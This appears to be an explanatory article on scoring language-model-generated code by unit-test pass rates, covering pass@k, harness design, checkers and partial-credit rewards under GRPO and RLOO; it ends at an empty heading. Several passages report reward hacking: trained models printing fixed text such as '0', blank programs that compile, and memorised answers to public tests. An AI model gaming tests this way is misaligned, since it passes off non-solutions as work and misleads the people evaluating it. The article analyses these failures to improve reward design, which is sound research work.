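# Scoring generated code by the fraction of unit tests passed

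## What does it mean to score a program by its unit tests?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a computer program from a description in ordinary language. To check whether the program works, researchers usually run it on unit tests, each of which has an input and a known correct answer. The program's score is the fraction of tests it passes, from 0 to 1. Researchers use this score, or a stricter version that is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, to compare models on benchmarks and as a reward for training them. They also use it to choose among several programs one model has written for the same problem.

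### Tests, suites and a buggy function

In software engineering, a unit test checks one small piece of a program, often a single function, on one input. Work on model-written code uses the term more loosely, for any input with a way to judge the output, including text that a whole program reads before it prints an answer. The tests for one problem form its test suite. The checker is the code that decides whether an output is correct, and the simplest checker accepts only an exact match with a stored answer. A candidate is one program that a model has written to solve a problem. Its pass rate is the fraction of tests in the suite that it passes. A candidate that passes every test is a full pass.

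Take this problem: given a non-empty list of whole numbers, return the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers. For the list [-2, 1, -3, 4, -1, 2, 1, -5, 4] the answer is 6, from the run 4, -1, 2, 1. Suppose a model writes this candidate:

```python
def max_subarray(numbers):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for x in numbers:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
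    return best
```

The variable `current` holds the largest sum of any run that ends at the present number, and `best` holds the largest sum so far. This method, known as Kadane's algorithm, is standard and sound, but the program wrongly starts `best` at 0. On [-3, -1], `current` becomes -3 and then -1. Neither is greater than 0, so the function returns 0 instead of -1. If a list contains at least one number that is zero or higher, the right answer is also zero or higher, so the wrong starting value does no harm.

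So the score depends on whether the suite contains an all-negative list. If one of ten tests is [-3, -1], the function passes 9 of 10, for a pass rate of 0.9. If [2, -1, 3] replaces that test, the same code passes 10 of 10. A suite of ten all-negative lists would give it 0. The pass rate therefore describes a program and a suite together, and it can change greatly with the choice of tests.

Often the model can't see the tests when it writes the program. Programming contests have long relied on such hidden tests. The problem statement shows a few sample inputs with answers, and the contest site judges entries on others. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used the same arrangement for a system that translated line-by-line descriptions into C++. One of its examples, a sorting program, has five public tests and eight hidden ones, and the system's output is accepted only if it compiles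 and passes all thirteen. One public test gives the program five different numbers to sort, while a hidden one gives it eight numbers in which 2 occurs twice, which would catch a program that drops duplicates.

### From matching text to counting tests

Earlier work often scored a program by its resemblance to a reference solution, commonly using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words. This works badly for code. The buggy function above differs from a correct one by a single value, and two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports BLEU scores for GPT-Neo, an early open language model, that rose from 27.1 on the easiest group of problems to 29.3 on the hardest, while the share of problems it solved fell from about 4% to zero.

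APPS, the benchmark they introduced, contains 10,000 Python problems from contest and practice websites, with an average of 21.2 tests per problem in the half that they set aside for evaluation. They reported two numbers for each model. The "test case average" is the mean pass rate over all problems:

$$\text{test case average} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{tests passed on problem } p}{\text{tests in the suite of problem } p}$$

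where *P* is the number of problems. "Strict accuracy" is the share of problems on which the candidate is a full pass. Suppose a benchmark has only two problems, and a model scores 9 out of 10 on the maximum-subarray problem and 2 out of 2 on the other. Its test case average is (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95 and its strict accuracy is 0.5. Because the average runs over problems, each test in the two-test suite weighs five times as much as a test in the ten-test suite.

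GPT-Neo's test case average on introductory problems was 14.68%, but it passed every test on only 3.90% of those problems. On competition problems, the figures were 6.54% and 0.00%. Hendrycks and colleagues argued for reporting the test case average because programs often handle ordinary inputs but miss a corner case, so strict accuracy could hide real improvement while models were weak. They expected later researchers to drop the test case average once models got better.

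About two months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the first GitHub Copilot. The paper reported only full passes, both on APPS and on its own benchmark. In the authors' account, the test case average had served only to reduce noise when strict results were very low. Researchers have since brought the fraction back as a training reward, for much the same reason they first used it, which is that full passes are rare on hard problems.

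### pass@k

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They scored models on it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* candidates from the model passes every test for a problem. They credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues, who had measured how often their system found an accepted program within a fixed number of attempts.

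The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw *k* candidates per problem and look, but the result then varies a lot from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n* of candidates (200 in their experiments), count the full passes *c*, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The bottom of the fraction counts all the ways to pick *k* candidates out of *n*. The top counts the ways to pick *k* that all fail.

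Say a model writes five candidates for the maximum-subarray problem and two of them are full passes. For *k* = 2 there are ten possible pairs, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 - 3/10 = 0.7. A simpler estimate uses the 40% pass rate directly and gives 1 - (1 - 0.4)² = 0.64. This estimate is too low on average, which is why the longer formula became the usual one. For *k* = 1 the longer formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of full passes.

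A candidate that passes 9 of 10 tests adds nothing to *c*, just like one that crashes on its first line. Pass@k also doesn't measure how hard it would be to generate another program that passes every test. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval at *k* = 1 and more than 70% at *k* = 100, so for many problems it could write a passing program but usually didn't.

Terminology varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use "pass rate" for the share of problems that a model solves. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "test-case pass rate" for the share of tests that one program passes, the sense defined above.

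### Choosing one program out of many

Scoring by pass@100 assumes that the good candidate can be identified. On a benchmark, the test suite identifies it. A person who wants one working program needs another way to find it, and the public tests in a problem statement often help. On APPS, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates per problem and kept those that passed the three sample tests in the statement. A random candidate solved an introductory problem 4.14% of the time before this filtering and 22.78% of the time after it.

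When a problem has no tests, the model can write some itself. *CodeT* (2022) uses model-written tests to help select among candidate programs, and reports a 7.4 percentage point gain in pass@1 on introductory APPS problems. The gain on competition problems was not significant.

This kind of selection can only be as good as the tests it uses. *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024) breaks down the failures of LPW, a method in which a model plans a program and then repairs it against visible tests. With GPT-3.5, the final program passed every visible test but failed a hidden one in 44.4% of the HumanEval problems that LPW failed. The share was under 30% for three rival methods, but mainly because they failed more problems overall.

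### The score as a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so nobody has to show it a correct program. In outline, a training step for one programming problem begins with the model writing a group of candidates, known as a rollout group (16 candidates in the experiments of Li and colleagues). The training system runs each candidate on the test suite and turns the result into a reward. It then adjusts the model so that candidates with rewards above the group's average become a little more likely, and those below it a little less likely.

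The two basic types of reward are fractional and all-or-nothing. A fractional reward equals the pass rate, or a weighted version of it, so the buggy maximum-subarray function earns 0.9 on the suite that contains [-3, -1]. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the same function earns 0.

How far a candidate's reward lies above or below the group's average is its advantage, and it sets the direction and size of the push on the model. The best-known recipe is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. If the *N* candidates in a group earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>N</sub>, the advantage of candidate *i* is

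$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as the point of comparison. GRPO does without that network, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

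In a zero-signal group, all the candidates earn the same reward, so the numerator is zero for every one of them and the model learns nothing from the problem. The standard deviation is also zero, so Li and colleagues, like most who implement the formula, add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

GRPO, in this form, also gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a candidate the same advantage. Training therefore makes the faulty line `best = 0` and the correct loop beneath it either both more likely or both less likely. The reward doesn't identify which line was at fault.

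REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, compares each candidate with the average of the *others*:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this method, which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, to training language models on human preferences. The average leaves out the candidate's own reward, so it doesn't depend on the candidate being judged. Subtracting it therefore makes the updates less noisy without biasing them.

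The RLOO advantage equals *N*/(*N* - 1) times the difference between the reward and the group mean, where *N* is the group size. For a group of 16, that factor is about 1.07. GRPO differs mainly in dividing the difference by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow, so GRPO puts extra weight on such problems. According to *OR Else* (2026), the estimate also depends on the convention used to compute the standard deviation, the size of the group, and the variety of rewards in it.

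### Wrong verdicts

A test suite can accept a wrong program or reject a correct one. The first error is called a false positive, and an example is the maximum-subarray function tested on ten lists that all contain a positive number. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for false positives in APPS, where some problems have only two tests and some allow only the outputs YES and NO, so a lucky guess can pass. They checked by hand the 12 GPT-Neo programs that had passed a two-test suite and found that 8 were wrong. They reported a false positive rate below 1% because they divided those 8 by the 886 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not really solved. The figure of 8 out of 12 is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a program that has passed both tests.

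A false negative is a correct program that the suite rejects. Suppose the maximum-subarray problem had left out the words "one or more". Some textbooks allow an empty run, with sum 0, which makes 0 the right answer for [-3, -1]. If the test author assumed this without saying so, a candidate that returns -1 fails even though it solves the problem as stated, while the function that starts at 0 passes.

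Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS had no false negatives, since its tests came from websites with many users. Chen and colleagues were less confident about the training problems they collected for Codex, some of which did not fully specify the required function. They had Codex write 100 candidates for each problem and threw out every problem on which none passed. This removed ambiguous problems, along with sound ones that were too hard for the model.

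## How does a program's behaviour become a number?

A test harness is the software that runs candidates and scores them. It extracts the code from the model's answer, runs it on each test, passes the output to the checker and combines the verdicts into a score. A simple harness that computes the pass rate could look like this:

```python
def score(answer, suite):
    code = extract_code(answer)
    if code is None:
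        return 0.0
    passed = 0
    for test in suite:
        run = run_in_new_process(code, test.input, time_limit=5)
        if run.harness_error:
            return None      # no score: retry, or leave this candidate out
        if run.timed_out or run.crashed:
            continue         # counts as a failed test
        if checker(test, run.output):
            passed += 1
    return passed / len(suite)
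```

Nearly every line involves a choice that can change the score of the same program.

### Extracting and starting the program

Models usually surround their code with explanation, so the harness looks for a marked code block. If a response contains a faulty version followed by a corrected one, a harness that takes the first block scores the faulty version. A correct program can also score 0 if the model doesn't mark it as code. Some developers therefore reward the format too. The example in Swift's *Code Training with GRPO*, a guide to a training toolkit, weights the format reward at 0.1 and the test reward at 1.0.

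Training runs also cap the length of an answer, and a model that reasons at length may hit the cap before it finishes the program. Scoring such an answer 0 would discourage long reasoning, whatever the quality of the code. Training for DeepCoder, an open coding model from 2025, instead left cut-off answers out of the update, according to Agentica's documentation, *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*.

The harness then starts the candidate in a separate process. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *RLTF* that they first used the published APPS test code, which relied on Python's error handling to survive a crash. Python can't catch a segmentation fault, in which the operating system stops a program for accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. One candidate with this fault could leave the whole harness stuck, so they moved every test into a separate process. This keeps a crash from spreading, but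 it doesn't by itself protect the machine's files or network.

The harness commonly supplies the input in one of two ways. It can call a function, as in `max_subarray([-3, -1])`, and inspect the value it returns. Or it can run a whole program and feed it text through standard input, the channel that normally carries what a user types. The program must then also read the text correctly and print its answer in the required format.

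Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give examples of programs that fail at this last step. One reads a number and computes its double but never prints it. Another prints the label "Result:" before the right number, and a strict checker rejects it. In several models' failures on contest-style problems, they found that about 60% were wrong output, 25% no output, 8% timeouts, 5% crashes and 2% memory errors. They regard many of these failures as near misses. That's plausible for a missing print statement, but a program that does nothing also produces no output.

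### Timeouts and harness errors

Some candidates loop forever, so every harness needs a time limit. Contest sites also use the limit to reject algorithms that are correct but too slow. But running time depends on the machine as well as the program. A correct program that takes four seconds on an idle computer may take six when hundreds of other candidates share the processor, and so fail a five-second limit.

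The score also depends on whether the time limit applies to each test or to the whole suite. The teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows three seconds for all the tests together, so a correct program that needs half a second per test would pass a suite of five but time out on a suite of ten. Limits are longer for tasks in large software projects, but developers still shorten them to save time. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training an agent to fix bugs in existing projects. Its developers allowed five minutes for the tests, while the official evaluation allows thirty. A correct fix would earn no reward in training if the project's selected tests took ten minutes.

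Small details of the harness can matter just as much. Open-R1 is Hugging Face's open project to reproduce the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tizkova's *How Hugging Face Is Using E2B to Replicate DeepSeek-R1* prints the project's reward function for code, which gives each test five seconds. If a candidate exits with an error, the function counts a failed test and moves on. But it doesn't catch the exception Python raises when the time runs out, so one slow test ends the loop and the function returns no fraction, even if the candidate passed every earlier test.

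A harness can also fail for reasons unrelated to the candidate, for instance when the service that runs the code is unreachable. If such an error reaches the Open-R1 function, the function gives every candidate in the batch a reward of 0. Under GRPO, the group-based training method described above, this wastes the step, because every group becomes a zero-signal group. An error that affects only one candidate can do more harm. If a correct program gets 0 by mistake while others in its group get 1, training makes the correct program less likely. The pseudocode above returns no score after a harness error, so that the harness can try again.

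### What the checker accepts

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard verdicts of programming contests for training. A candidate's result on each test is "accepted", "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded", "memory limit exceeded", "compile error" or "runtime error". Only "accepted" counts as a pass. The other five help people diagnose failures, and some reward schemes score them differently.

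Whether an output is marked "accepted" or "wrong answer" depends on the checker. An exact comparison of text rejects an answer with an extra space at the end of a line, so most checkers ignore such spaces. Exact comparison can also reject correct decimal answers. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which doesn't match a stored answer of 0.3. Checkers usually handle this by accepting any number within a small distance of the stored one, such as a millionth. If the distance is too large, the checker accepts answers from programs that lose precision, which may be the mistake the test should catch.

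Problems with several valid answers are harder to check. Swift gives an example from Open-R1's training data. The program receives a list of words made of 0s and 1s and must reverse as few as possible so that all the words can be arranged in a chain, with each word starting with the last character of the previous one. No two words may end up identical. The list 0001, 1000, 0011, 0111 needs one reversal, of either the third word or the fourth. The problem statement allows any valid choice, but the stored output has the third word, so a correct program that picks the fourth fails the test. The same test contains another list with six valid choices, so only one of twelve valid combinations matches the stored output.

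A reliable checker for this problem would reverse the words the candidate program selects and then check whether the chain works. Someone has to write a checker for each such problem, and many training sets store only one output for each test.

The Open-R1 checker can also be too lenient. It compares the program's output with the stored output line by line and stops at the end of the shorter one. The stored output for the word problem starts with a line that contains only "1", so a program that prints 1 and exits passes the test. Since the example has only one test, this program's pass rate is 1. A comment in the code says that the text comparison is a stopgap until someone writes a proper checker.

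### Which tests count

The pass rate gives each test equal weight, however much it covers. The test in the word problem contains four lists, and a mistake on any one of them fails the whole test. If each list had its own test, a program that handles three of the four would score 0.75 instead of 0.

To save time, a harness can stop at the first failed test. This doesn't change an all-or-nothing reward, because one failure already determines the result, but it makes a fraction depend on the order of the tests. Fu and colleagues count only the tests passed before the first failure, divide by the total number of tests and square the result. A candidate that passes seven of ten tests gets 0.7 before squaring if its three failures come last, but 0 if it fails the first test.

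Running only a sample of the tests also saves time, and it affects the two basic rewards differently. If the harness picks five of the ten tests at random, the candidate's pass rate on the sample is still 0.7 on average. But sometimes all five will be tests it passes. The probability of that is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{21}{252} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

So an all-or-nothing reward, which would be 0 on the full suite, is 1 about one time in twelve. If the candidate fails only one of the ten tests, the reward is 1 half the time.

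When a problem had many tests, DeepCoder's developers used the 15 hardest instead of a random sample. *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary of the project, explains that they judged difficulty by the length of the input. Long inputs are good at exposing slow algorithms, but length is only a rough guide to difficulty. The list [-3, -1], which exposes the buggy maximum-subarray function, has only two numbers, so it would probably be among the first tests dropped.

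### Turning verdicts into a reward

If a candidate program passes *p* of the *n* tests in a suite, its fractional reward is *p*/*n*, and its all-or-nothing reward is 1 if *p* = *n* and 0 otherwise. For example, a program that passes seven of ten tests, and runs without error but prints a wrong answer on the other three, earns 0.7 under the fractional rule and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. A third family, staged rewards, also distinguishes between programs by how far they get before they fail.

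*Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022) describes an early reward that doesn't use tests. Code gets 1 if it compiles and -1 if it doesn't. The paper modifies this reward, warning that reinforcement learning readily exploits the fact that a blank program can also compile.

The best-known staged reward comes from Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*. They used four levels:

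$$R = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if the program does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{if it stops with a runtime error} \\ -0.3 & \text{if it runs but fails any test} \\ +1.0 & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

The candidate with seven passes gets -0.3, the same as a program that runs and gives ten wrong answers. So the levels reward progress towards a program that runs, but not progress from one passed test to nine. To get finer feedback, Le and colleagues trained a second network to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its internal state to estimate the value of each token.

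Later work reused the four levels unchanged. PPOCoder, the method in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses them when a problem has tests. For problems without tests, the reward is 1 if the program compiles and -1 if it doesn't. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) also uses the four levels.

Liu and colleagues wanted the reward to reflect the number of tests passed as well. They kept the levels for programs that run and added a term that grows with the pass rate:

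$$R_{\text{ratio}} = -0.3 + 1.3 \cdot \frac{p}{n}$$

This gives the candidate with seven passes -0.3 + 0.91 = 0.61, because the new term is added to the -0.3 for failing some tests. The method also penalises particular lines. If Python reports an error on line 12, such as an undefined variable, the penalty applies only to that line. When a program times out, no single line is obviously at fault, so the penalty applies to the whole program.

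They tested these additions one at a time on APPS with a small model, CodeT5. Supervised training alone gave a pass@1 of 1.30%. The levels raised it to 1.37%, the line penalties to 1.41% and the ratio term to 1.45%. On the 5,000 evaluation problems, the last increase amounts to about two more solved problems, too few to show that the pass rate helped. The trained models wrote fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile, but many of the repaired programs gave wrong answers.

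### Paying for a program that merely runs

Sijwali and Saha went further in paying for partial progress. They were worried that many candidates pass no tests at all. A plain fraction gives all of these 0, whether the program is nonsense or lacks only a print statement. Their reward for correctness therefore has five stages:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error or can't run | 0.0 |
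| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything at all | 0.6 |
| Passes *p* of *n* tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × *p*/*n* |

The candidate with seven passes earns 0.88. A program that prints one arbitrary word and exits earns 0.6, and solving the problem adds only another 0.4. The full reward narrows this gap further because it gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and a separate security check a weight of 0.4. The one-word program therefore earns 0.76 if the security check finds no problems.

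Sijwali and Saha tried the reward on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and evaluated each version on 20 problems. After supervised training, 45% of the programs had valid syntax. The best version trained with reinforcement learning reached 60%, or three more programs out of 20. It was the only version to pass any test, and it did so on one problem. This version continued from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so the extra training may explain the difference. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and say it still needs a comparison with an all-or-nothing reward.

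The reported average rewards are also puzzling. The supervised model averaged 0.40, which is exactly what the security check contributes when it finds no problems. But if 45% of the programs had valid syntax, the stages should have added at least 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.2, or about 0.05. The reported average doesn't seem to use the staged reward, so it can't show whether the model was progressing through the stages.

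*Agnostics* (2025) provides more direct evidence that such partial rewards can backfire. In an experiment with Lua, a program received 0.2 if it finished without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if it passed every test. The reward from 0.2 scores rose faster than the reward from full passes. Many of the programs the researchers inspected ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0", and the models solved fewer problems than the comparison model. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards on execution wherever tests exist and keeping any extra rewards in line with the final test results, a condition the 0.2 reward did not meet.

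Here is how the different rewards treat a program that prints something but passes no tests, the candidate with seven passes, and a full pass:

| Reward | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Four levels of Le and colleagues | -0.3 | -0.3 | 1 |
| Ratio term of Liu and colleagues | -0.3 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Payment for running in *Agnostics* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
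| Stages of Sijwali and Saha | 0.6 | 0.88 | 1 |

Some of these differences would disappear under GRPO, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The ratio term would then have the same effect as the plain fraction. The five stages would too, unless some candidates in the group print nothing.

### Who uses which reward

Open-R1 uses the plain fraction for contest problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME, a training method from 2025, does the same and also estimates rewards for the individual steps of an answer. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) adopts PRIME's reward and its set of 25,300 programming problems. The paper uses the fraction instead of a reward that is only ever 0 or 1 because the fraction gives the model more to learn from. More recent variants weight the tests by difficulty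 or correct for how common each pass rate is.

All-or-nothing rewards are still the usual choice with GRPO and related methods, according to *Beyond Binary* (2026), which criticises them for giving so little feedback on hard problems. DeepCoder, a prominent example, rewarded a program only if it passed all the selected tests, with a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the developers did this to keep the model from learning tricks, such as printing memorised answers to the public tests. A program that does this passes those few tests and fails the rest, so scoring by the fraction of tests passed would give it partial credit. DeepCoder's rule gives it nothing, though it would still reward a trick that worked on every test.

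An all-or-nothing reward depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If one of ten stored answers is wrong, a correct program's pass rate drops to 0.9, but its all-or-nothing reward drops to 0. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed DeepCoder, found flawed or missing tests in some popular datasets and say that the misleading rewards made training unstable. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, they also required at least five tests per problem, which makes an incorrect program less likely to pass them all by luck.

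DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. The whole gain can't be attributed to the reward, since the developers also filtered the data, changed GRPO and let the model write longer answers. Thinking Machines' *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker* describes a similar training method for a newer and smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Its pass@1 on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems rose from 23.6% to 52.4% after 190 training steps.

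DeepSWE applies the same rule to bug fixing. Some of its tests fail before the fix and should pass afterwards, and others already pass and should keep passing. An agent gets 1 if its change passes all the selected tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Together AI says this was to keep things simple. Running the tests was already a heavy load, since each training step in the final run started 512 containers, which are isolated copies of a project and the software it needs.

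The developers left an attempt out of the update if the agent ran out of time, steps or text length before submitting an answer, even if its code passed the tests. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps and then change unrelated files, and rewarding the whole attempt would encourage those changes too.

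## What does partial credit change in the training signal?

GRPO and RLOO use a candidate's reward only relative to the rewards of the other candidates for the same problem. A program that passes 80% of its tests can therefore become more or less likely, depending on the rest of its rollout group. Partial credit affects both whether a group provides any training signal and which programs training makes more likely. A group of four is enough to show both effects, though real training runs often use 8 to 16 candidates.

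### When no candidate passes every test

Suppose four candidates have pass rates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. An all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0, so the group provides no training signal.

With a fractional reward, the average is 0.6, and the candidates differ from it by -0.4, -0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(-0.4)^2 + (-0.1)^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.075} \approx 0.274.$$

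GRPO divides each difference by this number, which gives advantages of about -1.46, -0.37, +0.73 and +1.10. Training now makes the two higher-scoring programs more likely and the other two less likely.

All four programs are still wrong, so the update helps only if a higher pass rate means a program is closer to correct. The buggy maximum-subarray function needs only a different starting value, so it seems reasonable to reward it. But a program that tries every possible answer can also pass nine tests out of ten, then run out of time on the longest input, and fixing it takes a different algorithm. A program with the right algorithm and a small indexing mistake might pass only two tests. If both programs are in the same group, scoring by the fraction passed pushes the model towards the wrong approach and away from the right one.

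### How often groups carry no signal

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a group carries no signal if all its candidates fail or all of them pass. If each of *N* candidates independently has a probability *p* of passing every test, the probability of a zero-signal group is

$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

With ten candidates, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is about 60% for a problem that the model solves either 5% or 95% of the time, but only 0.2% for one that it solves half the time. So an all-or-nothing reward wastes most of the work on problems that are far too hard or far too easy for the model.

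*Beyond Binary* reports training runs with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled a group of ten attempts per problem, and within each attempt the model could revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results. Under the all-or-nothing reward, between 60% and 70% of groups typically had no signal. With the researchers' own reward, which includes a weighted form of partial credit, the share stayed below 25% for most of training. Some of that drop may come from another feature of their reward, which is also lower for a full pass that took more revisions and so can separate attempts that all succeeded. But rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed also reduced the share substantially.

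The pattern is similar for bug fixing in existing projects. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on groups of eight attempts per bug. The all-or-nothing reward gave a signal in 47.9% of groups, and a weighted form of partial credit gave one in 75.1%. These figures come from separate training runs, in which the models made different attempts, so Xu and colleagues also scored one set of attempts both ways. The all-or-nothing reward gave a signal in 48.1% of those groups and the weighted reward in 75.0%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the scoring.

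Any group of candidates that gives a training signal under the all-or-nothing reward also gives one under the fraction, because it contains a full pass, which scores 1, and a failure, which scores less. The fraction gives no signal when every candidate passes all the tests, or when all of them fail the same number. Suppose every candidate for the maximum-subarray problem starts `best` at 0 and fails only the one test in ten that uses an all-negative list. All of them earn 0.9, so the model learns nothing about the mistake they share.

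### When one candidate passes every test

Partial credit also changes the signal in groups where an all-or-nothing reward already works. Take four candidates with pass rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their all-or-nothing rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Their fractional rewards have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.320. The advantages are:

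| Pass rate | GRPO, all-or-nothing | GRPO, fraction | RLOO, all-or-nothing | RLOO, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.73 | +0.78 | +1.00 | +0.33 |
| 0.9 | -0.58 | +0.47 | -0.33 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | -0.58 | +0.47 | -0.33 | +0.20 |
| 0.2 | -0.58 | -1.72 | -0.33 | -0.73 |

The all-or-nothing reward favours the full pass and discourages the other three programs. The fractional reward also favours the two programs that fail a test. Their advantages under GRPO add up to +0.94, more than the full pass's +0.78. The fractional reward also changes the strongest push in the group from favouring the best program to discouraging the worst.

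RLOO gives advantages of different sizes but the same signs, because both methods compare a candidate with the group's average. The two programs at 0.9 get positive advantages because the one at 0.2 pulls the average below 0.9. If that candidate had also scored 0.9, GRPO would give the full pass +1.73 and the other three -0.58 each, the same as under the all-or-nothing reward. Whether training encourages a nearly complete program can therefore depend on how poorly a separate attempt scored.

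This encouragement may be temporary. If two of the four candidates passed every test and the other two scored 0.9, the average would be 0.95 and the incomplete programs would score below it. A model that keeps improving on a problem will eventually reach this point. On a problem where full passes stay rare, the model may keep learning from programs that fail the same test.

Partial credit matters little if the tests in a suite nearly always pass or fail together, because the fraction is then close to 0 or 1. Li and colleagues checked for this while training a 7-billion-parameter model with the fractional reward and 16 candidates per group. In the groups that had any signal, 47.2% of the candidates passed some tests but not all, and 77.5% of these groups contained at least three different pass rates. So in most of these groups, the fraction ranked the candidates in more detail than pass-or-fail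 scoring could.

### When the candidates are almost tied

Now take a suite of 100 tests, where three candidates pass 50 and the fourth passes 51. The average reward is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is about 0.00433. Under GRPO, the fourth candidate's advantage is

$$\frac{0.51 - 0.5025}{0.00433} \approx +1.73,$$

and the other three get -0.58 each. These are the same advantages as for a full pass among three failures under the all-or-nothing reward. One extra test in a hundred has as much effect as being the only candidate to solve the problem.

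This happens because GRPO's advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards in a group. In their GRPO runs, Xu and colleagues used the sample standard deviation, which divides by *N* - 1 instead of *N* and would lower the advantage from 1.73 to 1.5.

RLOO doesn't rescale its advantages, so small differences in score produce small advantages. The candidate with 51 passes gets 0.51 - 0.50 = +0.01, and the others get about -0.003. A program that passed every test would get +1 if the other three passed none.

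When rewards are only 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation can't magnify small differences in this way. In a group of eight that contains both values, the standard deviation is between about 0.33 and 0.5, so the scale varies by a factor of at most about 1.5 between groups. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, contrast this bound with fractional rewards. They trained models to recommend lists of films, using Reddit threads in which several people had answered the same request. One of their rewards for a recommended film was the share of those people who had named it. If only one list in a group scores above zero, and it does so with a single film, its advantage is the same whether one person out of 40 named that film or all 40 did. By the same reasoning, GRPO can magnify the reward for passing one test in a suite of 100 up to a hundredfold.

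They describe this as a worst case. One training run with the averaged reward became unstable after about 850 steps, but with a different model and a control on answer length, the same reward worked about as well as their preferred 0-or-1 reward.

The magnification is useful if the extra test reveals a real improvement. For example, the 51st test might be an all-negative list that no candidate had handled correctly before. But it might instead have a tight time limit that the other three programs missed because the machine was busy, and GRPO would reinforce the passing program just as strongly.

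Two other papers suggest the second possibility deserves attention. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates. The bound doubles when the variance of the rewards for a problem halves and everything else stays the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without dividing by the standard deviation when rewards were finely graded but noisy, like the scores of a learned reward model. The division made little difference for sparse rewards without noise. Test results fall between these cases, because most tests give the same result every time, but a test may not when the program's running time is close to the limit.

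*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that two variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO drops groups in which it is zero. Dropping those groups wouldn't help with a near-tie, because a lead of one test is enough to keep the group. However, Li and colleagues, who compared the two rewards for code, suggest that dividing by the standard deviation can strengthen the signal from partly working programs when full passes are scarce, which may explain why the fraction sped up early learning more under GRPO than under RLOO.

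### Why easy tests can outweigh hard ones

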